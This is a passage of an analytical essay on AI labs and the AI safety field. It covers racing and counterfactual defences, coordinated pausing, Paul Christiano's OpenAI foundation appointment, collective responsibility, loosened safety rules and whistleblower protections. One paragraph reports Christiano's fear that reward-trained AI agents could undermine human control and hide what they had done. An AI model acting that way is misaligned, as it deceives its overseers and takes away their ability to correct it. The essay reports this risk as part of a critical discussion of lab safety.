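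The 12 per cent figure is the most questionable. Being ahead makes AI safer only if the lab gives up some of its lead to be careful, and a lab that kept racing would leave the risk near 24 per cent. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, thinks a pause will achieve much more later, and that a voluntary pause now might use up the opportunity for a better one. He may be right, but outsiders can't distinguish a lab that is keeping its lead for a later pause from one that will never give it up. A binding promise to pause would have helped them tell the difference, but Anthropic has withdrawn the one it made.

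### Who started the race?

In the example, the race is already under way when the lab joins it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic contributed more to the race they joined. OpenAI began as an answer to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders built the models that put OpenAI ahead, then left to compete with it. Suppose Amodei's work at OpenAI raised the risk from 15 to 20 per cent, and founding Anthropic then lowered it to 19.2 per cent. He would have been right to found Anthropic, but his two decisions together would have raised the risk by 4.2 percentage points.

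Amodei could fairly answer that he had to choose from the situation he was in, and that staying out of the race would not undo his part in starting it. The objection still matters to an immanent critic because people who helped start the race but describe it as something that happened to them have misunderstood their own practice. They may misjudge their next contribution in the same way.

Critics disagree about how much the early labs contributed. Ngo criticizes the labs harshly, but he rejects Hao's view that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. He thinks she underestimates how steadily computing power was getting cheaper. If so, somebody would have built these models eventually, and the early labs are responsible for how soon it happened. That could still be a serious charge, because people working on alignment needed the time.

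### When every lab is the careful one

Ngo does not remember how OpenAI's staff justified releasing ChatGPT on safety grounds, but he expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. The most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers who also said they were motivated by alignment and were giving the same excuse. Ngo calls this a colossal failure of coordination.

The earlier numbers show how this can happen. Suppose two labs each think the other is careless. Each believes the risk is 20 per cent if it leaves the field to its rival, 12 per cent if it enters and leads, and 24 per cent if it enters and the rival leads. With an even chance of leading, each expects its entry to lower the risk to 18 per cent, so both enter. If neither is really more careful than the other, and a race carries a risk of 24 per cent whoever wins, then together they have raised the risk by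 four points, though each expected to lower it by two.

Both labs did the arithmetic correctly but misjudged themselves, and they could find this out only by comparing notes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* similarly argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic each think themselves twice as likely as the other to build AI safely, the rational thing is to share what they know and either find out whose approach is better or combine the two. But the same reply to Ngo argues that this wouldn't work with xAI or Chinese developers, because they make no serious attempt to check that their models are aligned.

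Google DeepMind has written the defence into its safety rules. Before releasing a model, the company may consider whether others already offer similar models with few safeguards, in which case "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This is sensible for a single lab, since withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same thing elsewhere. But if every lab adopted the rule, each careless release would excuse the next. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards.

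### Filling in the unknowns

Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so people have to guess, and a founder who badly wants to build AI is poorly placed to guess fairly. Ngo recalls colleagues at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to general AI than the reinforcement learning the company preferred, so speeding them up would be good for safety. Alignment researchers at all three labs then scaled up language models and added reinforcement learning to them. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. That goes a little far, since someone could sincerely think a language model with some reinforcement learning is safer than a system built on reinforcement learning alone. But the researchers did end up doing what they would have done without any concern for safety.

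Ngo compares this kind of reasoning to an investor who thinks the stock market is in a bubble but offers to put your money in and take it out just before the crash. The plan could work, but it depends on predicting what many other people will do while they try to predict the same thing, and everyone who tries it makes the bubble bigger.

Kulveit, commenting on Ngo's memoir, doubts that people in the labs usually decide to risk everyone's lives for money. He thinks money and status shift their beliefs until the rewarding action seems harmless or even helpful. In his view, intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. Another commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but would rather not die. So some people can resist these incentives, though Kulveit thinks few can for long.

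Ngo's remedy is a rule. When you decide whether to join a lab or start one, assume that you are choosing for many more people than yourself. He gives six reasons:

- Your choice helps to set norms for the field.
- Other people will copy it, or feel freer to do the same.
- Underestimating your influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it.
- If you were right about the danger of AI, you may be right about other things too, and so have more influence than most.
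- People who reason as you do will tend to reach the same decision, even if they never hear about yours.
- Many people have the moral intuition, associated with Immanuel Kant, that you should act only in ways you could want everyone to act.

A founder who followed the rule would ask what happens if everyone who thinks they are the careful one enters the race, which in the two-lab example raises the risk.

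The rule's obvious weakness is that careless developers won't follow it. If all the careful people stay out, they leave the field to the people they were worried about. The harm depends on how much careless developers rely on careful ones for talent and discoveries. When OpenAI was building GPT-2 and GPT-3, hardly anyone else was willing to fund such models, so the people who built them could have slowed the field a good deal by refusing. Today several rivals are close behind. The counterfactual defence is therefore a considerably better reason to stay in the race in 2026 than it was to start it. Ngo admits that the rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions, and that following it will sometimes mean missing a chance to do good.

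### Can competition explain the gap?

Marx wanted critics to explain a contradiction as well as point it out. The obvious explanation here is that competition and the need for capital would push even sincere people into building what they fear. On 28 July 2026, lab employees said much the same about themselves in *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

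The signatories wanted tools for pacing AI because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The world might need to "buy time", and nobody yet had the technical or political means to slow everyone down together. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

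Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. He reprints an early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. Most employees did not sign, but the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, many of whom did.

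Sceptics suspected that the companies wanted to advertise their products or shape regulation in their own favour. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, answered that all the signatories he knew were sincere (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". That is hard to read as marketing. Sincerity is a good answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but if Kulveit is right that incentives change what people believe, it is weak evidence that the signatories' reasoning is sound.

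Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. This model fits a contest for customers or prestige better than it fits survival, because a catastrophe would kill the winner too. If two labs cared only about avoiding catastrophe and thought each other equally careful, neither would gain by racing. So competition pushes people who fear extinction to race only if they also want something else, such as to win or to repay their investors, or if they don't trust their rivals to be careful. Coxon and Marks both reported that distrust.

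The other motive is money. Amodei wrote in January that the "trap" is the trillions of dollars at stake, according to Quartz. By July, Axios reported, about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI. A lab needs billions to train a frontier model and can raise that money only from people who expect a return. If one lab slows down alone, its investors and staff may move to another that hasn't, and after a few years the leading labs will be those whose leaders always found a reason to continue. This can happen without anyone lying, and new leaders, however sincere, would face the same investors.

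Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signatories had been far too gentle. He went through the letter clause by clause and objected to its opening, which says AI could bring a dramatically better future but that the outcome "is not guaranteed". Experts disagree, he wrote, about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90 per cent, and if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shares some of this frustration but thinks the vague wording was necessary to get so many important people to sign. Unlike a city closing a bridge, though, an AI lab that stops has to worry that a less careful lab will build the same thing.

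### Choices that nobody forced

If competition were the whole explanation, labs would be careful wherever care would barely slow them down, but often they haven't been. No rival made OpenAI threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares, and dropping most of the threat did no visible harm to its position. OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team, whose seven members all moved to other jobs in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It may have had a good reason to reorganise, but a company with thousands of employees can't have needed to reassign seven of them to survive.

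Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters are a less clear case. Running them on contractors' exchanges would presumably have cost little compared with training a model, and it's hard to see what the company gained by leaving them off. But people in a hurry overlook things, so competition may have contributed indirectly.

Labs have also slowed down on their own when they were worried enough. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI paused again over Astra in August, and Anthropic has put off its next training run by at least six weeks. These pauses were short, and a year-long pause would be different. Still, both companies remained among the leaders, which suggests that they have somewhat more freedom than "no one can slow down alone" implies.

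Coordination was always an option besides racing and stopping alone. *Coordinated Pausing*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were new, proposed that frontier developers coordinate pauses based on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026. In September, the legislators behind three state AI laws urged the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately rather than wait for Washington, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

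The labs have an excuse for hesitating, since competitors who agree to produce less can get into trouble with antitrust law, as Penington noted. But a lab could at least publish a conditional promise to pause for a stated time if certain named rivals do the same and let outsiders check. If the rivals refused, the lab would lose nothing. Amodei, and later Altman and Brockman, have proposed that the industry agree on limits, which is a step towards this. If a lab says only competition prevents it from slowing down, but won't say what it would do if its competitors agreed, people have a reason to doubt the excuse.

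At best, the counterfactual defence shows that a careful lab should be in the race, not that the lab had to make each of these choices once it was there.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's foundation

Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 raised the same question about one person. The foundation announced that he would join its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

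Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that full automation of AI research could be anywhere from several months to several years away. OpenAI had predicted that it might be possible within 18 months. Once it happened, he thought, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, and he believed the result would be superintelligent AI. Developers currently train AI agents to maximize reward, and he feared that this could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. If people built superintelligence without much better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". He described his risk estimates as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

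He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He did not argue that competition left the company no choice. He wrote that making the risk acceptable would require international coordination, but that developers could do a lot alone, including slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common standards. This is a higher standard than many people in the labs set for themselves.

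Ngo was dismayed, and wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity. In his view, the most important lesson of the past decade is how AI companies captured AI safety, and people can't learn it unless they discuss those companies honestly. He interpreted Christiano's new position as a commitment not to discuss them honestly. He also resigned from Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, because he thought Christiano's outlook had shaped its strategy more than anyone else's.

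Christiano's choice is easier to defend than the founding of a lab. OpenAI had to find a second director who would stay off the company's board, so if Christiano had declined, someone else would have taken the seat, quite possibly someone who knew less about alignment. Taking it did not add a competitor to the race. Ngo's rule also weakens this defense less, because there are so few such seats that the field would still have plenty of independent critics if thoughtful people filled them all.

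But the appointment has drawbacks. Christiano's name may make OpenAI look safer to recruits and regulators, although he wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing its safety practices. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire government officials to influence policy. Christiano kept his job as an adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he had worked on testing frontier models, but to avoid a conflict of interest he will not work there on any model evaluations or on anything that concerns OpenAI. So OpenAI's foundation has gained an expert, while the government body that tests models from OpenAI and its rivals has lost some of his help. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the safety committee can do and how much his reduced role will hurt the government's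 work, and outsiders know little about either.

If Christiano is right that the chance of disaster within three years is about 15 per cent, reducing it even slightly would be worth more than almost anything else he could do. That is a good reason to take the job, but it would be just as good a reason to stay if the committee turned out to be powerless. To guard against staying for that reason, he could follow another of Ngo's suggestions and publish the beliefs his decision depends on, then say so openly if one proves false or he changes his mind.

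Christiano has asked the world to judge OpenAI, and every other developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but he has not said publicly what result would make him leave. The foundation calls him an independent voice and says it wants directors who will challenge prevailing assumptions. Ngo looked for criticism of OpenAI that Christiano had published while he worked there and found none, though Ngo admits he did no better himself.

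## Can a divided field contradict its own ideals?

Christiano and Ngo have both worried for years that people will lose control of AI, yet one joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and the other was dismayed that he did. They disagreed with each other, but neither contradicted himself. A critic might see a contradiction by treating "AI safety" as a single actor that helped to run OpenAI and denounced it in the same month. Likewise, if one person campaigns for a pause and another trains models, a critic is wrong to accuse the field of saying one thing and doing another.

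This objection doesn't excuse a company that breaks its own promise, but it could undermine every charge against the movement as a whole. How far it does so depends on how much people in the field disagree and whether they are in any way answerable for one another.

### How far people in the field disagree

The research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews held with AI safety experts from March 2023 to February 2024. Seven of the experts found it at least somewhat plausible that a misaligned AI would take over the world, and two explicitly rejected the idea. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and worried more that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power. Three of the experts thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, while one supported it.

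Five of the experts interviewed thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, said that if people worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Another expert thought OpenAI might have done good overall by showing the public what AI could do. These numbers are all minimums, because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone. The interviews also left out some of the field's most pessimistic people, because nobody from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, was available.

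The more recent *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended an invitation-only summit in February 2026. The organisers asked how likely it was that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent, but answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine people said 70 per cent or more. Some of this spread comes from the wording, since a few respondents did not count a loss of power if human values survived. The attendees also disagreed about how many resources should go to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more than those who expected it later.

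Even this survey probably understates the disagreement. One commenter guessed that the people invited represented only about 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. Another listed five schools of thought, centred on MIRI, the pause campaign, academic machine learning, research on society and groups of AI systems, and Anthropic. A summit attendee thought about half of these were decently represented.

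Opinions also vary with where people work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports 25 interviews, in which researchers at frontier labs said they regularly discussed AI improving itself, while academics were systematically sceptical. Many people who join labs to make AI safer still think the labs are in an unacceptably dangerous race, according to *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025). Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the community has split into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a forum post that repeats his claim, puts most of effective altruism's money and influence in that camp.

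People in the field disagree about what the field believes. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which asked for votes in July 2026, explained that people its organisers had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood.

But the disagreement may not extend to values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses the arguments that optimists and pessimists about AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and finds that they differed mainly over causes and predictions, not morality. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of the safety field, and the analysis covers only what they said aloud. The February survey suggests the same, though, since its respondents argued about probabilities and budgets, and none argued that extinction would be acceptable. If people share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it, a critic can still hold each of them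 to the aim, but can't use one person's strategy as evidence that another is inconsistent.

### When a group can answer for what it does

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether groups can deserve blame. In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), the American philosopher Peter French distinguished two kinds of group. An aggregate is a mere collection of people, such as a crowd at a bus stop. Blaming it is shorthand for blaming the people in it. If they all leave and others arrive, it is a different crowd. A conglomerate, such as a company or an army, has a decision-making procedure, defined roles, and standards that its members must follow. It remains the same organisation when its members change, and it can be at fault even if no single member is to blame for all of what it did.

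Christian List and Philip Pettit set out more exact conditions in *Group Agency* (2011). A group is an agent if it forms views about the world, has aims, and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. It is fit to be held responsible if it also faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which of them it takes.

Consistency is harder for groups than it sounds. Imagine three people who each have a perfectly coherent opinion about AI.

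| | AI could well kill everyone | If it could, the labs should stop | The labs should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause campaigner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab researcher | Yes | No | No |
| Doubtful academic | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, though none of the three has made a mistake. List and Pettit use this problem to argue that a group can't become an agent just by adding up its members' opinions. It also needs a way to notice and repair the inconsistency, such as voting only on the premises and accepting what follows. A poll could therefore make the AI safety field appear to believe that AI might kill everyone, that such a danger would be reason to stop, and that the labs should carry on, even if no one in the field believed all three.

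Virginia Held argued in a 1970 article that even a random collection of people can be responsible for something. If passengers in a subway carriage watch one man beat another, and they could easily stop him together, she thought they are to blame for doing nothing, because any reasonable person could see what to do. In her harder case, strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building, and he dies while they argue about how to free him. She didn't blame them for failing to carry out a rescue plan, because no plan was obviously right, but she thought they could be to blame for not organising themselves well enough to choose one.

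### From a company to a movement

OpenAI is a conglomerate. It has directors, a chief executive, a Charter and lawyers, and it still owed its Superalignment team computing power after the people who made the promise had left. It also met List and Pettit's conditions when it decided what to do about that promise, because the choice mattered, the team's leader had been complaining about the shortage of computing power, and OpenAI controlled its own computers. Disagreement among the staff does not excuse the company. A petition about pacing AI signed by 394 employees is evidence about those employees, but OpenAI is still responsible for its own decisions.

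A funder is usually an agent too, and often an easier one to examine because it is small. Open Philanthropy decided to make a grant to OpenAI, wrote down its reasons, and said how it would judge the result. It is responsible for the grant and for whether it followed up properly, but much less responsible for what OpenAI did later, because one board seat gave it influence but not control.

A forum is partly an agent. LessWrong has staff who run the site, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, restricts who may join. According to Transformer, newcomers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. The people who made that rule can be held responsible for it, but nobody at LessWrong decides what its users think. When thousands of people vote on posts, they produce a ranking that looks like a collective verdict, though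 no one has weighed the evidence on the group's behalf.

"AI safety" as a whole has no decision procedure, no list of members, and nobody who can speak for it, so by French's definition it is an aggregate. Held's argument might still apply, since the field's leading figures knew one another, went to the same events and sometimes shared houses. Whether to support OpenAI was a difficult question in 2017, so we can't blame them as we would the passengers in the subway carriage. They are more like the strangers at the collapsed building, because they could have found a way to settle the question, for instance by agreeing on what evidence would show that helping the labs had been a mistake.

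The comparison is limited because Held's strangers could all see the trapped man, whereas people in AI safety were scattered over several countries and disagreed about whether there was an emergency. A student who had just read her first essay on alignment was in no position to organise anyone. If Held is right, people with money, reputations or large audiences are mainly to blame for not organising. *Pacing the Frontier* shows that such people could act together across competing companies, although by then the race was well under way.

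### What a community tolerates

Some groups have more in common than a crowd does but, unlike a company, have no common will. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, defines a tribe as people who see AI as more than a product or a job, share core assumptions about it, feel a sense of camaraderie, and use some of the same events, funders or forums. Much of AI safety fits this definition, either as one tribe or as several.

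Groups like this can steer people without giving orders. Transformer describes a tight circle of donors linked to effective altruism who pay for many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. One of them, MATS, is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Alex Altair, who had been choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the fashion for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks function inside, partly to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grantmakers. He has his own research agenda to promote, but his explanation is plausible, because young researchers can see who gets jobs and choose what to study accordingly.

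She can also see whom people criticise. On Stahl's account, a community with a norm judges its members' behaviour and also their judgements. People react to someone who breaks the rule, and then to whoever complains about the breach or fails to. Ngo admitted that he downvoted a discussion of whether OpenAI was making things worse. This is a small example of judging a judgement, and it made questioning OpenAI's policies slightly less rewarding. If many people did the same, the community had a norm against criticising the labs, even if none of them would have said they endorsed it.

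The philosopher Larry May argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1992) that people can share responsibility for harm they didn't cause directly if their attitudes helped create a climate in which others were more likely to cause it. By this argument, someone in AI safety who never worked for a lab could still share some responsibility for what the labs did, depending on what she did and could have changed. A funder who quietly preferred applicants on good terms with the labs would have a large share, while an ordinary forum user who kept quiet would have a very small one. Ben Hoffman, who publicly attacked Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017, would have almost none.

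The evidence for such a norm is thin, however. Ngo's memoir is one man's recollection of the years before ChatGPT. By 2023, Filan was willing to make his comparison with oil companies under his own name, and Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told the same interviewer that the AI safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Three interviewees complained that the community was too cosy with the labs. People who are afraid to criticise don't usually do it on the record. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* provides better evidence that some silence remained in 2025. It reports that some lab employees thought the race unacceptable but weren't saying so publicly.

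*Have we already lost?* makes a much stronger claim about the ties within the field, that the AI safety community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic". It attributes this to Anthropic's commercial success and the number of people who moved there from OpenAI. If that were true, Anthropic's decisions would nearly be the community's decisions, and the objection from disagreement would be much weaker. But the claim is exaggerated, because MIRI and the pause campaigners exist outside Anthropic and spend a lot of their time attacking it.

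### Blaming an out-group

Charges against a loose community easily become attacks on people the speaker dislikes. In the argument on LessWrong after Christiano's appointment, one commenter complained that Ngo, Yudkowsky and others had begun "railing against the moral failings of a nebulous outgroup", by which the commenter meant effective altruists. The commenter's main example was a post that called this group immoral without naming anyone who had lied. The post also didn't explain how people should weigh saying what they believe against, for example, joining OpenAI to study how AI might improve itself and publishing what they learn.

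The argument also showed how easily a critic can move the boundary of a group. Yudkowsky had written that effective altruism was continuing its tradition of doing the worst possible thing about AI. Someone replied that two well-known effective altruists had earlier been prominent at Yudkowsky's own institute, and asked why they didn't count as his people. Yudkowsky answered that it had not been hard to tell, early on, who belonged to which side. Another participant saw a real difference in how the two sides think, but said it was hard to explain without semi-private gossip. They may both be right, but nobody else can check a division that rests on someone's memory, and a critic who can decide afterwards who belonged to the guilty group can always exclude his own side.

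*Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a farewell post by a pause campaigner, is a clear example of the problem. It tells readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, "You should all be ashamed of your complicity". Some of those readers work at labs and could reasonably feel accused, but others give money for malaria nets or support a pause themselves. Accusing them all together will make the innocent readers resentful and let anyone who has done something wrong hide among them.

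The post's writer goes beyond blaming people, promising to give other people's positions in effective altruism "zero deference" and to stop treating lab employees as friends. On Stahl's account, if enough campaigners and lab employees stop recognising one another's right to object, they will no longer share any norms, and so will no longer belong to a community that could contradict its own norms.

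None of this clears anyone of inconsistency. The commenter who complained about the out-group conceded that coalitions sometimes break down and that people may then be right to say so. The poster who put most of effective altruism in the racing camp at least asked for counterexamples, which gave readers a way to prove him wrong. Vagueness about who belongs to the movement can also help the people being criticized. People can't fairly take credit for belonging to the movement that warned the world about AI and then deny that the movement exists when someone mentions the labs.

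### Does immanent critique need a single agent?

Marx and Adorno thought a divided society could contradict its own ideals. They aimed their criticism at societies full of conflict, and Marx thought the conflict was what needed criticizing. In a passage that Stahl quotes, he argued that a state can't remove the contradiction between its administrators' good intentions and their means of acting on them, because the state is built on that contradiction, so he didn't need to show that any official had contradicted himself.

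A critic could argue that people in AI safety are collectively working against the aim they share, even though each of them may be consistent. Some people's warnings help persuade founders that AI is worth building, the labs hire young people alarmed by those warnings, and some funders of safety research also invest in a lab. To show that the movement has worked against its aim, the critic would need the same kind of evidence that any claim of backfire requires.

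Disagreement can even help such a critic. Stahl says his approach doesn't assume that a practice has one set of norms or self-understanding, and that investigators may find conflicting commitments. He also mentions a common sociological finding that people of low standing often repeat the dominant group's view of their way of life while treating one another by quite different principles. A critic of the labs could look for something similar. If safety staff publicly repeat that a careful company makes the race safer, but privately admire colleagues who refuse to take part in it, their admiration would reveal a norm missing from the company's official story.

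Immanent critique can explain what is wrong with a practice without finding an agent to blame. But only people and organisations can respond to criticism by apologising or changing their policies, so a critic who wants someone to act, or who says someone has done wrong, has to name them.

### A test for a fair charge

A fair charge of self-contradiction should therefore name five things:

1. The agent: the person or organisation that is supposed to have gone wrong.
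2. The norm: a standard this agent professed, or one that its own conduct shows it accepts.
3. The act: what it did, or what it failed to do when it should have acted.
4. The power to do otherwise: a real alternative that it could have chosen at the time.
5. The link: the reason why this norm applied to this act, and, if other people did the damage, how the agent contributed.

Here is how three charges do.

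| | OpenAI broke its promise to the Superalignment team | People in AI safety discouraged criticism of OpenAI | AI safety started the AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | OpenAI | Funders, moderators and forum users who did so | Nobody in particular |
| Norm | A public promise of computing power | Differential progress, for those who professed it | Differential progress, which some founders never professed |
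| Act | Closing the team after ten months | Downvotes, silence, perhaps decisions about grants | Many acts by different people over more than a decade |
| Power to do otherwise | OpenAI controlled its computers | Large for funders, small for most users | Different for each person |
| Link | The promise was to this team | Depends on how many people did it, which nobody has counted | Missing |

The first charge stands unless OpenAI rebuts it with published figures. The second is strong enough to investigate, and it already succeeds in a small way against Ngo, who has admitted it.

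The third charge fails as it stands, but a critic can split it into narrower charges. One could be that Open Philanthropy, which professed to be reducing the risk from AI, gave $30 million to OpenAI, a company racing to build AI, when it could have refused. The critic has then identified an agent, a norm, an act and an alternative. The only point left to argue is whether the grant violated the norm, since Open Philanthropy expected its seat on the board to make OpenAI safer.

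## When practice and ideal conflict, which gives way?

Stahl points out that proving a lab's conduct doesn't match its ideal doesn't show which of the two should change. The lab can change its conduct, which is what critics usually want. It can also lower the ideal, or keep the ideal's wording and reinterpret it until the conduct fits.

OpenAI changed its practice in 2024, when it released most former employees from their promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that media coverage made the company back down and that the law offered those employees very little protection. Anthropic lowered an ideal in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to stop whenever its safeguards weren't ready.

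The word "harmless" is an example of reinterpretation. Many people took up AI safety because they feared a catastrophe. But when Anthropic trained an early assistant to be harmless, its main examples of harm included gender bias and calling mentally ill people "crazy", according to *What just happened?*. Ngo objects that this mixed alignment research with ideological control. Even someone who doesn't share his politics can see that a lab could report less harmful models without making a catastrophe less likely. Ngo recalls that most alignment researchers at OpenAI regarded similar work as a step towards guarding against much greater dangers. That is a reasonable defence, since engineers who learn to filter insults may later need to filter instructions for weapons, but somebody has to check that the work goes on to address those dangers.

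### Learning or retreat?

People sometimes lower an ideal because they have learned that it was a bad one, as OpenAI may have done when it gave up its early enthusiasm for open publication. This is hard to confirm, because a company that is only backing away from its ideals will also say it has learned something.

Timing helps to distinguish a principled change to a rule from a convenient one. If a lab announces a change long before the old rule would get in its way, people can discuss its reasons while no finished product depends on the outcome. OpenAI did fairly well on this in 2018, when it warned in its Charter that it expected to publish less. Anthropic did badly in May 2025, when it narrowed a security standard about a week before releasing a model that had to meet it.

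Someone who revises a rule because she has learned something should be able to say what she used to believe, what she found out, and why the rule's original purpose no longer applies or is better served another way. Saying that the world has changed is not enough unless she can point to a change she hadn't already allowed for when she made the rule.

Who benefits from the changes also matters. Suppose a lab has revised its safety rules five times, and each revision made them easier to follow. If honest revisions were equally likely to tighten or loosen the rules, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But a careful lab may deliberately start with rules that are too strict. If each honest revision had an 80 per cent chance of loosening them, five in a row would happen about a third of the time (0.8⁵). A run of convenient changes is therefore a reason to examine each one more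 closely, but it doesn't prove bad faith.

An inconvenient change is better evidence of sincerity than a convenient one. Ngo gives the example of MIRI, which decided to keep its research private by default because it feared that the results would help people build more capable AI. A nonprofit that depends on donations gives up a good deal by hiding its work, though secrecy also spares its researchers some criticism.

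### Stating the beliefs behind a strategy

Ngo proposes a norm that would make such judgements easier. Under it, people who make complicated decisions about AI would say publicly which beliefs those decisions depend on, and would acknowledge when one turns out to be false or when they come to rely on different ones. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement.

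Ngo's main example is Anthropic. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, employees and the wider field would have known how to respond when the company began advancing the frontier. Ngo noted in August 2026 that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the change. No one has proved that Anthropic ever promised not to advance capabilities, but that uncertainty supports Ngo's proposal, since a public statement would have settled what people could expect.

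Ngo wants people to demand honest conversations about what went wrong, and then to use the answers when they decide whom to work for, fund or associate with. He doesn't want a central body to judge anyone. He has said he considers research valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. He also applies the norm to himself, and asks readers to tell him if he holds others to a higher standard than himself.

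So far this is one man's proposal, and few people have followed it. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for looking back on his RLHF work, but says that almost none of the others who most influenced the field, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have published anything similar. People can also comply without risking much, by stating beliefs too vague for any evidence to count against them or making forecasts that nobody can check for twenty years.

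The norm also requires people to act against their own interests. Jan Kulveit replied to Ngo that most people find it much easier to follow a rule that their incentives support. He thinks that people who do resist their incentives usually let the fear of doom override everything else they want, which he considers unhealthy and bad for their research. He guesses that changing the incentives would be better than relying on self-sacrifice. The other proposals are attempts to change the incentives.

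### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblower laws make it less risky for employees to reveal what their employer is doing. In the United States, the federal law that protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public covers only government employees. State laws mostly protect only reports of illegal acts, a gap that *Right to Warn* criticized in 2024.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to employees of AI companies. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate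 committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but Congress had not yet agreed on a final text.

California's SB 53 already gives whistleblowers some protection. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that it covers warnings of danger only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovers a serious flaw may not know whether it could hurt 40 people or 60. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

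Even with a good law, employees still have to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide it's safer to keep quiet.

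These laws also only partly cover a lab's failure to live up to its own ideals. An employee who reveals that her lab has quietly dropped a promised test may have no protection unless dropping it was dangerous or illegal. It can be illegal under SB 53 if the test was part of the lab's published framework.

### Audits under the White House Accord

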